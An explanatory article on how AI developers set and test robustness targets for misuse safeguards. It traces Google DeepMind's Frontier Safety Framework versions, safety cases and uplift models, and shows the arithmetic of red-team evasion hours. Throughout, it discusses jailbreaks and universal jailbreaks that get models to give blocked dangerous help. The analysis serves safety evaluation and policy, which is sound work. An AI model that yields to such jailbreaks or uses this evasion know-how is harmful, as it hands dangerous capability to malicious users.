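# Robustness targets for AI safeguards: showing that they resist misuse before a model is released

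## The release condition and the terms it uses

A robustness target specifies how hard an AI model's safeguards must be to evade before the developer releases the model. Safeguards are the measures that keep users from getting dangerous help out of a model, such as training that makes it refuse, filters on requests and answers, monitoring, account bans and identity checks. The developer sets the target in advance, tests the safeguards against it, and holds the model back until they pass.

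Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, set out this condition on 17 May 2024 in version 1.0 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework*, a set of procedures for models whose abilities could lead to severe harm. It appears under Deployment Level 2 in a table of protective measures. The developer first sets a robustness target based on a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated deployment. The safety case covers the model's dangerous ability and how the model will reach users. The developer deploys the model only after the safeguards' robustness "has been demonstrated to meet the target". Google DeepMind has since revised the framework several times, up to the version described in *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*.

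### Four deployment levels

Google numbered its deployment levels from 0 to 3, with tighter control of the dangerous ability at each step.

| Deployment level | Measures | What the developer must show |
|---|---|---|
| 0: Status quo | Safety fine-tuning (extra training towards safe behaviour) and filters against general misuse | No stated standard |
| 1: Mitigations targeting the critical capability | Where appropriate, the full set of current industry safeguards against misuse of the particular ability, with periodic red-teaming | No stated standard |
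| 2: Safety case with red team validation | Safeguards similar to those of Level 1, plus some protection against misuse inside the company | Before release, robustness that meets the target |
| 3: Prevention of access | Highly restricted and monitored internal use, high security; the technical means are an open research problem | High confidence that nobody can reach the ability at all |

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) defines a red team as a group of people with a paid or other incentive to show a developer, safely, that they can evade its safeguards. Level 1 already includes such a team but sets no pass mark. Suppose, with invented figures, that a red team needs 40 hours to get its first useful answer out of a protected model. At Level 1, the engineers learn where a filter is weak and may repair it, but the framework doesn't make the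 release depend on the result, so the test might as well take place afterwards. At Level 2, where the safeguards may be identical, the developer has already set the number of hours it requires. If that number is 100, the developer delays the release.

Level 2 also allows for some failure. Google describes the Level 2 safeguards as "aimed at keeping numbers of incidents below a prespecified amount", and that amount need not be zero. Only Level 3 calls for complete prevention, and the technology for that did not exist. *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework* (Dragan, King and Dafoe, 2024), which announced the scheme, argues that the strictest available measures would not be right for every model, because strong protection may slow innovation and put useful abilities out of many people's reach. Somebody therefore has to decide how much resistance is enough, but version 1.0 gives neither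 a number nor a unit for it.

### One model and one novice

A critical capability is an ability that could lead to severe harm without safeguards, such as helping a novice develop a biological threat. Google calls the threshold at which such an ability becomes dangerous a Critical Capability Level. Version 1.0 has seven, covering autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine-learning research. A model reaches the biosecurity level for amateurs when it can significantly enable a non-expert to develop known biological threats, in a way that could increase the person's ability to cause severe harm "compared to other means".

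Those other means are the baseline for uplift, the increase in a person's chance of causing harm that comes from having the model. A novice who could learn just as much from the open internet gets no uplift. Researchers can study uplift by comparing how people perform a task with and without the model, which *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls an uplift study. The term "novice" also needs a definition, and Clymer and colleagues use a person with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 available.

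A model's deployment context is who gets access to it, on what terms, at what scale and through which product. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "operational context" and lists who can access a model, and in what ways, among its key elements. The biology model might go to a few vetted laboratories or to anyone with a free account, and a malicious novice is much more likely to be among the free-account users. Google deploys its models in many different ways, so its deployment context is more complicated than that of a company with one chatbot and one programming interface. *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind* (Shah, Farquhar and Dragan, 2024) identifies this variety of deployments as the key difference between Google DeepMind's framework and those of its rivals Anthropic and OpenAI.

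Safeguards, which Google calls deployment mitigations, are meant to keep the novice from using the model's knowledge of biology to do harm. The UK AI Security Institute, in *Principles for safeguard evaluation*, sorts them by function. System safeguards keep a person who already has access from getting harmful answers. For the biology model, these would include refusal training and classifiers, which are separate programs that check requests and answers and block the dangerous ones. Access safeguards, such as identity checks and bans, keep the person from using the model at all. Maintenance safeguards, such as a standing reward for reports of new weaknesses, keep the other two types effective over time.

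A jailbreak is an input that gets the model to give help its safeguards should have blocked. One jailbreak may produce only one answer, but the novice in this case needs help with a whole project. A universal jailbreak is much more serious because it is a reusable method that works on nearly all blocked requests in a domain. Clymer and colleagues define the term more strictly, as a procedure, automatic or trivial for a person to carry out, that turns any question into one the model answers as if it had no safeguards.

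To find out how close users can come to such results, the developer runs a safeguard evaluation, which tests how much effort it takes to get help from the model that its safeguards are meant to block. In Clymer and colleagues' design, experts on the threat write a representative set of harmful requests, and the red team tries to get the model to fulfill them. Each member's work produces a curve showing how many requests were fulfilled for the time spent evading the safeguards.

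Even after a good result, a persistent novice might still get through. The risk that remains with safeguards in place is the residual risk. Marginal risk is the risk that a release adds to what people can already do with other available models and tools. If a freely downloadable model already gives equally good biological help, releasing another with the same weaknesses may add little. Clymer and colleagues estimate the added risk by taking the risk with the protected assistant in use and subtracting the risk that would exist without it. Bengio and colleagues warn that when releases are judged by marginal risk, a series of small increases, each acceptable on its own, can add up to a large one.

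All these estimates go into the safety case. Buhl and colleagues insist that the case be an argument about outcomes, not a list of good practices the developer followed, and that reviewers presume the system unsafe until the argument convinces them. In their account, a developer presents the case to support a release, whereas at Deployment Level 2 the case already appears when the developer sets the target. The two uses are compatible. To argue that the biology model is safe enough, a developer has to explain how much resistance would keep novices' chances acceptably low, which gives the target. It then has to use the red team to show that the safeguards offer this much resistance.

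### Capability, resistance and the weights

A capability threshold concerns what a model can do, while a robustness target concerns how hard it is to make the model do it once safeguards are in place. Testers want to measure capability on a model without safeguards, one that its developer has trained to answer every request. Clymer and colleagues call this the pre-mitigation assistant. Google also counts abilities that a model would gain from any reasonably foreseeable further training, or from software built around it. A better filter doesn't change what the underlying model can do, so a model that is over the threshold for biology stays over it.

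A developer needs a robustness target only if the model reaches the threshold. Below it, the developer can argue that the model is too weak to cause serious harm even if someone tries to misuse it. Clymer and colleagues begin their example after this argument has failed. Capability tests confirm that the assistant, without safeguards, would meaningfully help someone trying to cause such harm, so the case for release has to rest on the safeguards.

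Google aimed to run "early warning evaluations" at every sixfold increase in effective compute, a measure that combines model size, data, computing power and algorithmic progress, and after every three months of fine-tuning. The tests were to include enough margin to give warning before a model crossed the threshold between two rounds. In May 2024, Dragan and colleagues described the risks as "beyond the reach of present-day models". By early 2026, according to Bengio and colleagues, several developers had released models with additional safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

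Deployment safeguards do nothing against a person who has the model's weights, the learned numerical parameters from which it runs, because that person can run the model privately and remove the safeguards. The biology model might withstand every jailbreak that a red team tries and still be dangerous because a thief can copy its weights. Google therefore rates the security of the weights on a separate five-level scale, from Security Level 0, which is ordinary industry practice, to Security Level 4, at which the weights are generally inaccessible to human staff. The AI Security Institute likewise leaves protection against model theft out of its principles for evaluating safeguards. A developer that publishes the weights for download gives up this protection by choice and cannot recall the copies.

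The deployment and security scales overlap only where Deployment Level 2 includes Security Level 2 as part of its protection against misuse by insiders. Under Security Level 2, nobody outside the core research team can open the raw weights alone unless the business need justifies an exception.

### Illustrative levels and the missing commitments

The wording of Deployment Level 2 is strict, but version 1.0 did little to commit Google to it. Google called the options in the table "illustrative" and expected to tailor them to different uses and risks. It left for future work the question of which deployment level would apply to which capability, so it did not specify whether a model that crossed the biological threshold would have to meet a robustness target. The numbering can mislead, because "Bio amateur enablement level 1" has no connection with Deployment Level 1.

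One general passage covers every threshold. If a model reached the early-warning thresholds before suitable protections were ready, Google would pause further deployment or development, or use additional protocols, such as more precise tests, to ensure that no model with a critical capability was released without appropriate mitigations. This is a form of withholding, which means not releasing a model, or not releasing it widely, until it meets a stated condition. The passage does not specify which mitigations are appropriate, so the release condition remains open.

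The document quickly drew criticism. In a forum post headed *deepmind frontier safety framework*, Zach Stein-Perlman doubted whether it belonged with the "responsible scaling policies" of other developers. He objected that it contained no commitments, that it hardly discussed how safety practices should depend on the results of risk assessments, and that its deployment practices were vague and dealt only with misuse. The text supports his first objection, since Google writes repeatedly of what it aims to do and never uses the word "commit". His objection about assessment results is more serious, because a release condition has the form "if the tests show this, do that", and version 1.0 does not connect its capability thresholds to its deployment levels.

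Shah and colleagues, who work on the framework, accepted that it included no commitments. They said this was because the science was at an early stage and best practice would have to change, and that what ultimately matters is whether the work gets done. As evidence, they cited the dangerous-capability tests they had run and reported for Google's Gemini 1.5, and said these tests ruled out extreme risk with high confidence. This is a fair reply about capability testing, but it settles little about the release condition. A model without a critical capability never needs Deployment Level 2, so the Gemini 1.5 tests could not show what Google would do with a finished product whose safeguards fell short. Shah and colleagues did list the missing link between capability levels and mitigations as a high priority.

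Four days after the framework, Google made a firmer promise. It was one of sixteen organisations that signed the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). They agreed to set thresholds for intolerable risk and to adopt processes under which they deploy a model only if they assess that "residual risks would stay below the thresholds". In extreme cases, they would not develop or deploy the model at all. The commitments are voluntary, and the companies choose the thresholds, with outside input, and judge whether they have stayed below them. The commitments do not mention robustness targets, but a company could hardly estimate the residual risk of the biology model without some measure of how well its safeguards resist misuse.

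In practice, a developer applies the release condition in five steps. It sets a target for how much resistance the safeguards need, measures how much they provide, argues from the results that deployment is safe enough, decides whether to release the model, and, after a release, keeps the safeguards up to the target as new jailbreaks appear. The AI Security Institute recommends a similar five-step process but places the plan for regular reassessment before the release decision. Under that process, a developer without a credible plan for upkeep would not be ready to release the model, even if its safeguards had passed every test.

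## What a robustness target says and in what units

A red team can't test an instruction that the safeguards "must be robust". It has to know who the attacker is, what help the safeguards must deny, what to measure, what level counts as a pass, and how confident the developer must be in the result. Google required a target in version 1.0 of its framework without settling any of these five parts. A complete target might read as follows, with invented figures:

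*With 95% confidence, fewer than one in ten skilled jailbreakers, each working 100 hours through an ordinary paid account, can get accurate and usable answers to more than 5 of 50 requests that represent the work of developing a known biological threat.*

The attacker in the test is a skilled person with 100 hours and the same access as a customer. This person stands in for a malicious novice, who would probably be worse at evading safeguards, so the test errs on the strict side. The same test would be far too lenient if the developer were worried about a government agency with a full-time team.

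The safeguards are meant to stop attackers from getting usable answers to more than 5 of the 50 requests. Without this cut-off, testers would have to argue over every stray answer, including those that repeat a textbook. The measure is the share of attackers who pass the cut-off within their 100 hours, and the limit is one in ten.

A target reads well without a confidence level, so a developer can easily leave it out. Suppose the safeguards are slightly too weak, and exactly one in ten such attackers would succeed. A red team of *n* people working independently would then all fail with probability 0.9ⁿ. With ten people, the developer would have a 35% chance of a clean result even though the safeguards miss the target. Reducing that chance below 5% takes 29 people and 2,900 hours of skilled work. A developer that wants to allow for one success has to plan for 46 people from the start. The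 calculation also assumes that the red team is a fair sample of the attackers in the target, which no formula can guarantee.

### Units of resistance

The easiest measure to collect is the share of attack attempts that succeed. A program sends the model thousands of harmful requests, many of them combined with known jailbreaks, and counts how many the model fulfils. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At a 1% success rate, an attacker has a 63% chance of succeeding within 100 attempts and a 95% chance within 300. That rate may still be quite strong if the developer bans accounts after a few blocked requests, because few attackers will get 100 tries. The rate also depends on which attacks the testers chose. A developer can push it close to zero by blocking every jailbreak in the test set, but this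 doesn't show whether the model resists new ones.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, uses a related unit, a numerical limit on answers to restricted queries. A limit of this kind measures resistance only if the queries include serious attempts at evasion. A model that refuses 99 of 100 plainly worded requests may still give way to anyone who makes an effort.

Hours of expert work, or the money needed to buy them, are easier to compare with an attacker's resources. If a universal jailbreak takes 500 hours to find, at $100 an hour, it costs $50,000, which is beyond the novice with less than $30,000 whom Clymer and colleagues describe. But only the first person to find the jailbreak bears that cost, and if they publish the method, the novice can use it almost for free. Testers can measure the effort needed for a first success more quickly, but a first success may be one vague answer that leaves the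 attacker with 49 requests still to get through. A red team that finds nothing in 500 hours has shown only that people like its members would need more than 500 hours.

Hours also go out of date as a unit, since programs can take over part of the search for jailbreaks. One goal in Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* doesn't use them. In February 2026, Anthropic committed to building an internal method of finding jailbreaks in its chemical and biological classifiers that would match or exceed the combined ability of the hundreds of people who had taken part in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to report weaknesses. Anthropic planned to judge success in a report on whether its own findings were "more substantial in aggregate". It marked the goal as completed in October 2026, after comparing an automated system with bounties it had run from April to September. The goal sets a standard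 for the testers and no condition for release, but it shows that a developer can define an attacker by reference to a real group of people. However, nobody knows how a few hundred bounty hunters compare with the state-sponsored teams that Anthropic hopes eventually to stay ahead of.

Clymer and colleagues plot the number of requests fulfilled against the time spent on evasion, so the developer doesn't have to choose between measuring first successes and measuring universal jailbreaks. For example, two protected models, A and B, might each resist for 20 hours. The attacker on model A then finds a universal jailbreak and collects all 50 answers within the next hour. On model B, every further answer takes another 20 hours, so the full set would take 1,000. Both models have the same time to a first success, but their curves are very different. However, the curve counts all requests equally, even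 though one answer might remove the hardest obstacle in the attacker's project while ten others might repeat information available in any library. It is also expensive to produce, because experts have to write the requests and somebody has to grade the answers.

Grading measures the quality of the help, which a simple count of answers ignores. A jailbroken model's answer may be too vague to use, or wrong in a way that a novice wouldn't notice. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, has drafted a rating for cybersecurity jailbreaks that prioritizes quality. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, the forum scores each jailbreak from 0 to 3 on capability gain, capability scope, ease of deployment and ease of discovery, then adds the scores to get a final rating from low to critical.

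A capability gain of 0 means the jailbreak gives an attacker nothing beyond what existing models and tools offer. At 3, the jailbroken model performs about as well as one without safeguards. The gain also sets a minimum and a maximum for the rest of the rating, so a jailbreak that anyone could use but that offers nothing new still rates low. A jailbreak scores 0 on scope if it works for a single action or target, and 3 if it works without redesign across at least two unrelated kinds of attack.

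This draft rates individual jailbreaks, and a developer could turn it into a target by requiring, for example, that its red team find none above a certain rating. Such a target would shift over time, because the same jailbreak can fall from 2 to 0 as other tools improve, even if the safeguards haven't changed. The scores are also rankings rather than quantities, and adding them assumes that a step in ease of discovery counts as much as a step in scope. The forum advises against relying on the draft during the comment period, which ends on 21 December 2026.

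Expected incidents a year is the only one of these units that counts harm. A simple version multiplies three estimates:

*incidents a year = people who try × share who get past the safeguards × share of those who then cause an incident because of the help*

If 200 people try each year, 5% of them get through and 1% of those cause an incident, the result is 0.1 incidents a year, or one in ten years. A red team can inform only the 5% estimate. The other two depend on how many people want to cause such harm and how far the model's help would take them, and both are hard to observe. If each of the three estimates is too low by a factor of three, the true figure is 27 times as high, or 2.7 incidents a year.

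In version 1.0, Google didn't explain how to convert the number of incidents it wanted to stay below into the level of robustness its tests had to show. A developer needs both measures because safeguards are meant to prevent incidents, but it can't wait for incidents before deciding whether to release a model. The pass mark therefore has to be in a unit that testers can measure beforehand.

### A limit on wrongful refusals

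A model that refuses every question about biology would easily meet the example target, but it would be useless to doctors, students and vaccine researchers who need help with biology. A resistance figure therefore means little unless the developer also reports how many legitimate requests the same safeguards refuse.

Legitimate requests far outnumber malicious ones, so even an accurate classifier can block more of the former than the latter. Imagine that a model receives a million requests about biology a day and that 100 of them are malicious. A classifier that blocks 95 of the malicious requests and wrongly blocks 1% of the others will stop about 10,000 legitimate requests a day, more than 100 for every malicious one it stops. The developer can change this ratio by moving the classifier's cut-off, the score above which it blocks a request, but a stricter cut-off blocks more legitimate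 requests as well as more malicious ones. Google recognised in version 1.0 that some critical capabilities lie close to useful ones, and that the difficulty of distinguishing misuse from beneficial use depends on the capability. Where the two are harder to distinguish, achieving the same resistance to misuse means more wrongful refusals.

The limit on wrongful refusals needs a suitable denominator. Suppose a developer reports that it wrongly refuses 0.1% of all requests. If biology makes up 1% of requests and all the wrongful refusals fall there, it wrongly refuses one biology request in ten.

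The developer also has to measure resistance and refusals at the same settings. Otherwise it could use a strict cut-off for the red team's test and a looser one for customers. Exceeding the limit on refusals isn't dangerous in itself, but frustrated users will press the developer to loosen the safeguards, and the red team's result will then no longer apply to the product. The example target could end with a second clause: *and, at the same settings, the safeguards refuse no more than 1 in 200 legitimate requests about biology.* Google sets no such limit in version 3.1 of its framework. It relies instead on proportionality, the principle that safeguards should match the expected impact of the risk and so balance safety with innovation.

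### How developers word the condition

Google dropped the phrase "robustness target" after nine months. In version 2.0, published in February 2025, it replaced the four deployment levels with a single process for every model that reaches a Critical Capability Level for misuse. The developer works on the safeguards and the safety case together, testing robustness as it goes, and a corporate governance body then decides whether the case is adequate. In a footnote, Google says the process comes from Deployment Level 2, extends naturally to risks that had called for Level 3, and is worth applying to all critical capabilities. Google DeepMind's *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) presents the change as a more rigorous procedure.

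Version 2.0 was more rigorous in one respect, because it subjected every model over a misuse threshold to the condition, which version 1.0 had not guaranteed for any model. But Google also dropped the fixed order of setting the target first and testing afterwards. When engineers revise the safeguards and the argument for them in the same loop, they can adjust the argument to fit the results. The review also applied only to general availability, which Google defined as public release for production use without significant restrictions on users.

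Version 3.0, from September 2025, extended the review to all external deployments and gave "adequate" a meaning. Google would accept the safeguards if the evidence suggested that the increase in the likelihood of severe harm had come down to an "acceptable level". It listed factors that the safety case could consider:

- how much the safeguards reduce the risk
- how likely misuse and evasion are, and with what consequences
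- the scale of the deployment
- the capabilities and safeguards of other public models
- the record of past incidents

The word "acceptable" therefore predates version 3.1, which Google published in April 2026 and Google DeepMind still listed as the latest version in July. The main change in 3.1 is that reviewers now use a residual risk assessment to decide whether the residual risk is acceptable. The safety case, previously central to the process, becomes a supplement for models that reach a Critical Capability Level. Google also applies the assessment to models that reach a new, lower threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. This threshold, called a Tracked Capability Level, covers significant harm that falls short of severe.

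Google made the text firmer with two smaller edits in version 3.1. Version 3.0 had introduced the conditions for accepting a misuse risk with "if, for example", and Google removed "for example". It also changed its example of good evidence. In 3.0, the refusal rate and the resistance to jailbreaks had to imply a risk substantially below that of the same model without safeguards. Safeguards that removed nine-tenths of a very large risk could meet that condition and still be fairly easy to evade. In 3.1, the same two results have to imply that threat actors are unlikely to be able to circumvent the safeguards. This is close to a robustness target, since it includes a kind of attacker and a measure, but it uses the word "unlikely" instead of specifying a level.

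| Text | Condition for release | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Google, version 1.0 (May 2024) | Tests show that robustness meets a target set beforehand | The unit, the level, and which capabilities need a target |
| Google, version 2.0 (February 2025) | A governance body finds the safety case adequate before general availability | What makes a safety case adequate |
| Google, version 3.0 (September 2025) | The increase in the likelihood of severe harm is at an acceptable level before external deployment | The acceptable level |
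| Google, version 3.1 (April 2026) | A governance function finds the residual risk acceptable, with a safety case for critical capabilities | The acceptable level |
| OpenAI (November 2026) | Combined protections are sufficient for the model's capabilities and the access it offers | What is sufficient |

OpenAI's wording in the table comes from its *Managing frontier AI risk*, which describes a safety review before each stage from research to public release. The underlying policy is the company's Preparedness Framework, the counterpart of Google's document. In August 2026 OpenAI said it was rewriting the framework, much of which dated from 2023, because its models were approaching or crossing thresholds first outlined there, as The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported.

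The existing thresholds continued to apply in the meantime. On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its model Astra had met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. This means that, with the right tools and access, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI concluded that Astra needed stronger safeguards. The threshold describes an ability in fairly specific terms, but "sufficient" is a much less specific description of the protection that ability calls for. Google's framework has the same imbalance.

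Such wording is common in the industry. METR, a research organisation that helped to originate frontier AI safety policies, lists twelve published examples, including Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). METR describes their shared purpose as keeping risks at an acceptable level, but adds in a footnote that there was no consensus or clear framework for determining that level.

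### Whether the condition needs a number

Under version 3.1, Google will deem a model's residual risk acceptable if it assesses that the safeguards have reduced the risk to an acceptable level. This definition is circular, and the list of factors only partly fixes it. Suppose a red team needs 40 hours to get past a biology model's safeguards, and a reviewer at Google has to decide whether the residual risk is acceptable. She could answer either way without contradicting version 3.1. She can learn from the list that she should consider the scale of the deployment, for instance, but not how many more hours of resistance a public release requires than a private one.

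Critics can therefore object that nobody can fail such a condition. Even a very poor result breaches it only if the reviewer decides so, and she decides after seeing the result, when a product launch may depend on her answer. People outside the company can't check her judgment against a standard they have never seen. The commentary *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* similarly criticises Google for continuing to rely on internal judgment with limited external accountability.

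Google's defence is that the science of AI risk assessment is still developing, so its assessments "will often involve some level of subjective analysis". In version 2.0, Google gave a more specific reason for caution, saying that it had chosen its capability thresholds conservatively and that it was unclear how far they would translate into real-world harm. If nobody knows how many attacks would follow from an unprotected model, a requirement of 100 hours is little better justified than a requirement of 60. OpenAI has a similar difficulty with safety cases for training its models. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, OpenAI calls them an "aspirational north star" and doubts that it can yet make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings unforeseen complexity.

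Publishing a number would also give developers a reason to improve the score without making the safeguards much stronger. They could block the particular jailbreaks that the red team uses, hire a slower red team, or choose test requests that are easier to refuse. A number that suited human attackers in 2024 might also mean little once programs do most of the searching for jailbreaks.

These are good reasons not to write one number into a policy for every model and every year, but they are much weaker reasons against fixing a number for a single release before its tests begin, which Google promised to do in version 1.0. Such a number can be rough. A speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour lets a driver and a police officer agree on whether the driver broke it, even though 51 is hardly more dangerous than 49. A developer can also make it harder to optimise for the test by reserving part of it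 for a red team and a set of requests that the engineers have never seen. But a fixed number can still be set at the wrong level. If a developer picks 10 hours because its safeguards already withstand 12, the target is precise but provides very little protection.

A developer can also fail a condition that sets no absolute number. Anthropic's red-teaming goal had a deadline of 1 January 2027, and the company would have missed the goal if its automated system had found less than the bounty hunters did. Anthropic judged the comparison itself, so outsiders had to trust its report, but they knew beforehand what the report had to show. A release condition could similarly require, for example, that a named outside team with a fixed budget get no further with the protected model than it could with tools already available to the public.

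Under version 3.1, Google could still set a number for each model internally. It expects to combine its test results with experts' estimates of "other parameters", which suggests some form of calculation. But it doesn't promise to fix the number before it sees the results, so an outsider who hears that the residual risk is acceptable can't know whether the safeguards met a standard set in advance or Google chose the standard to fit the results.

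## Deriving the required resistance from the critical capability

A developer that wants a number for its safeguards can start from the amount of harm it would tolerate and work backwards. The simple formula for incidents a year is enough to show the method, and it is easier to rearrange in symbols:

*added incidents a year = A × q × u*

*A* is the number of people who try each year, *q* the chance that one of them gets past the safeguards, and *u* the added chance of success that full access to the AI model would give that person. Safeguards change only *q*. If the developer tolerates at most *T* added incidents a year, the target is:

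*q ≤ T / (A × u)*

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 50 people try to cause an incident each year, that full access raises each person's chance of success by two percentage points, and that the developer tolerates one added incident in 100 years. Without safeguards, the AI model would add 50 × 0.02 = 1 incident a year. The developer tolerates a hundredth of that, so *q* can be at most 1%.

A red team would struggle to test this limit directly. Testing the one-in-ten limit took 29 independent testers, all of whom failed, and a limit of one in 100 would take 299. Hours of resistance are easier to measure, and the developer can convert *q* into hours if it knows how long attackers would keep trying. Suppose the time people will spend on evasion is exponentially distributed with a mean of 40 hours, so the same fraction of the remaining attackers gives up each hour. After *h* hours, a fraction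 e^(−h/40) of attackers is still trying. If evasion also takes everyone equally long, only the people willing to spend that long get through. To keep that group to 1% of attackers, evasion has to take at least 40 × ln 100, or about 184 hours. Safeguards that held for the average 40 hours would let 37% of attackers through.

### Choosing the tolerated rate

*T* depends on how much risk people are willing to accept, so testing an AI model cannot determine it. Other industries have had to set such limits. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, give the example of US aviation, where the probability of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. In the UK nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and "broadly acceptable" below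 one in a million.

Koessler and colleagues regard regulators as the most legitimate bodies to set such limits for AI. Whoever sets them has to decide how to weigh harms against benefits, how much the cost of safeguards should count, and how to handle uncertainty in all of these. A company that sets its own *T* makes these decisions for people who gain nothing from its product.

A developer could also base *T* on its own earlier releases. Clymer and colleagues want safeguards to reduce the risk to that of a less capable assistant without safeguards. A developer that released a weaker model without special safeguards has already accepted whatever risk that model posed. Using that risk as the limit makes the developer consistent, although its earlier decision may have been a bad one.

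The required resistance can also be derived from a legal damage threshold. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) uses the one in California's SB-53, which counts an incident as catastrophic if it causes more than $1 billion of damage. The paper estimates that public access to an AI model as capable as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview would increase the damage from cybercrime by about $68 billion a year. To keep the increase below $1 billion, safeguards and access controls together would have to cut the exposure to about 1.5% of its level under public access, or to 0.74% for a limit of $500 million.

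These percentages play the same role as *q* in the simple formula. Anterola and colleagues call them audit targets. The targets rest on their own rough estimates and don't show that any existing safeguards are good enough. The comparison with the law is also loose, because the statute refers to a single incident, while they add up a year's damage. About 73% of their total comes from phishing, business email fraud and common malware, so a developer that adopted the 1.5% target would be preventing mostly small crimes, even though the limit comes from a law about catastrophes.

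### The uplift model

The simple formula uses the same *u* for everyone, but a person's chance of success depends on how long they work at it. Safeguards also slow many people down without stopping them. Clymer and colleagues account for both in a more detailed calculation, which they call an uplift model. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* presents it as a link between red-team results and release decisions, because a developer can't set a threshold for a measurement without knowing what risk each value implies.

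The uplift model has seven inputs.

| Input | Who or what supplies it |
|---|---|
| Attempts a year | Experts on the threat |
| Expected damage from a successful attempt | Experts on the threat |
| How long people will keep working on an attempt | Experts on the threat |
| Chance of success after a given time, without the AI model | Experts on the threat |
| Chance of success after a given time, with the unprotected AI model | The same experts, using capability tests |
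| Requests a novice would make per day to the unprotected AI model | The same experts, using capability tests |
| Time needed to evade the safeguards for a given number of requests | The safeguard evaluation |

The developer first estimates the risk in a world without the AI model. This takes two curves. The time-cost curve gives a novice's chance of success after any given amount of work, and the willingness-to-pay distribution shows how many novices would put in that much. Only projects of more than two weeks count as attempts. Averaging the first curve over the second gives the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the developer multiplies this by the number of attempts and the damage from each success:

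*R = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt*

In this formula, *R* is the yearly risk, *a* the number of attempts, *D* the damage per success, *p(t)* the chance of success after time *t*, and *f(t)* the distribution of the time people will spend.

The developer then repeats the calculation with the time-cost curve for the unprotected AI model, which is higher because the AI model's help saves time. To account for safeguards, the developer adds the time that evasion takes. For example, a novice might make five requests a day to the unprotected model and reach the hundredth after 20 days. If, according to the red team's curves, getting 100 answers takes another 40 days of evasion, the novice reaches the hundredth request after 60 days. The developer makes this adjustment for every number of requests, which stretches the time-cost curve to the right, and calculates the risk again. Subtracting the risk without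 the AI model gives the uplift.

The following example uses invented numbers and only three groups of novices. The safeguards make every stage take three times as long.

| Time a person will spend | People a year | Chance without the AI model | Chance with it, unprotected | Chance with it, protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 30 | 0% | 0.5% | 0% |
| 6 months | 15 | 0.2% | 4% | 1% |
| 24 months | 5 | 2% | 10% | 5% |
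| **Expected successes a year** | | **0.13** | **1.25** | **0.40** |

The AI model adds 1.12 successes a year without safeguards and 0.27 with them, so the safeguards remove about three-quarters of the added risk. The five most persistent attackers, a tenth of the total, account for more than half of what remains. To derive a target, the developer increases the slowdown in the calculation until the uplift falls to the tolerated level. The safeguards meet the target only if the red team finds at least that much slowdown in practice.

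The formulas need two corrections before use. The published formula for baseline risk uses the curve for the unprotected assistant, but by the definitions it should use the curve without an assistant. This must be a misprint, because the uplift could never be positive with the published curve.

The stretching step has a more serious flaw. Clymer and colleagues assume that novices will make the same requests in the same order, however long evasion takes. If the safeguards in the example caused a tenfold slowdown, people working for 24 months would get only as far as they could in 2.4 months with the unprotected AI model, which might give them a 1.2% chance of success. They would do better to work without the AI model, which would give them a 2% chance. Yet the formula would count the difference as harm prevented by the safeguards, and could give a negative uplift. A developer can avoid this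 error by never letting the protected curve fall below the curve for people working without the AI model.

### One jailbreak for many attackers

In both calculations, each attacker has to find a way past the safeguards without help. Once somebody publishes a universal jailbreak, the 184 hours in the first example no longer protect against anyone who has read it.

Suppose there is a 20% chance each year that somebody publishes such a jailbreak, and that it works for the whole year. *q* is then 0.2 × 100% + 0.8 × 1%, or 20.8%. The expected number of added incidents rises from 0.01 to about 0.21 a year, 21 times the tolerated rate. Making evasion harder for individuals would barely lower *q*, because the shared jailbreak accounts for 20 of the 20.8 percentage points. If the developer disabled the jailbreak within a month, so that only a twelfth of the year's attackers could use it, *q* would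 fall to about 2.7%, which is still above the 1% target but far lower than additional hours of resistance could achieve.

The person who publishes the jailbreak may have no intention of harming anyone. If 1,000 hobbyists each have a one-in-1,000 chance of finding and publishing one during the year, there is a 63% chance that at least one of them will. An AI model with many curious users can therefore be easier to misuse than one would expect from its number of malicious users.

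A shared jailbreak also concentrates the risk in rare years. Suppose that individuals could never get through on their own, but each year had a 1% chance of a jailbreak that let all 50 through. The long-run average would still be 0.01 added incidents a year. In 99 years out of 100 there would be no added incidents, and in the remaining year the developer should expect one and could well have two or three. People who want to avoid very bad years may want a stricter target than the average implies.

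Clymer and colleagues assume in their uplift model that attempts are independent, but examine shared jailbreaks in a separate simulation. In it, novices begin their attempts at random times, and the safeguards fail completely at a chosen moment. The risk then rises gradually, because each novice still has work to do. With their example settings, the risk takes three months to exceed the threshold, so a developer that can repair its safeguards or restrict access within one month has enough time.

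This result assumes that a published jailbreak doesn't encourage more people to try, and it also depends on the kind of harm. Clymer and colleagues say that a month would be too slow if a jailbreak let someone cause large-scale harm in a few days, and leave such cases as an open problem. For slower attacks, the simulation suggests that a robustness target should include a maximum repair time as well as the hours of resistance.

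### How far the inputs can move the target

The effect of an error depends on which input is wrong. The table shows the first example with one input at a time changed by a factor of ten.

| Change | Highest acceptable *q* | Hours of evasion required |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 184 |
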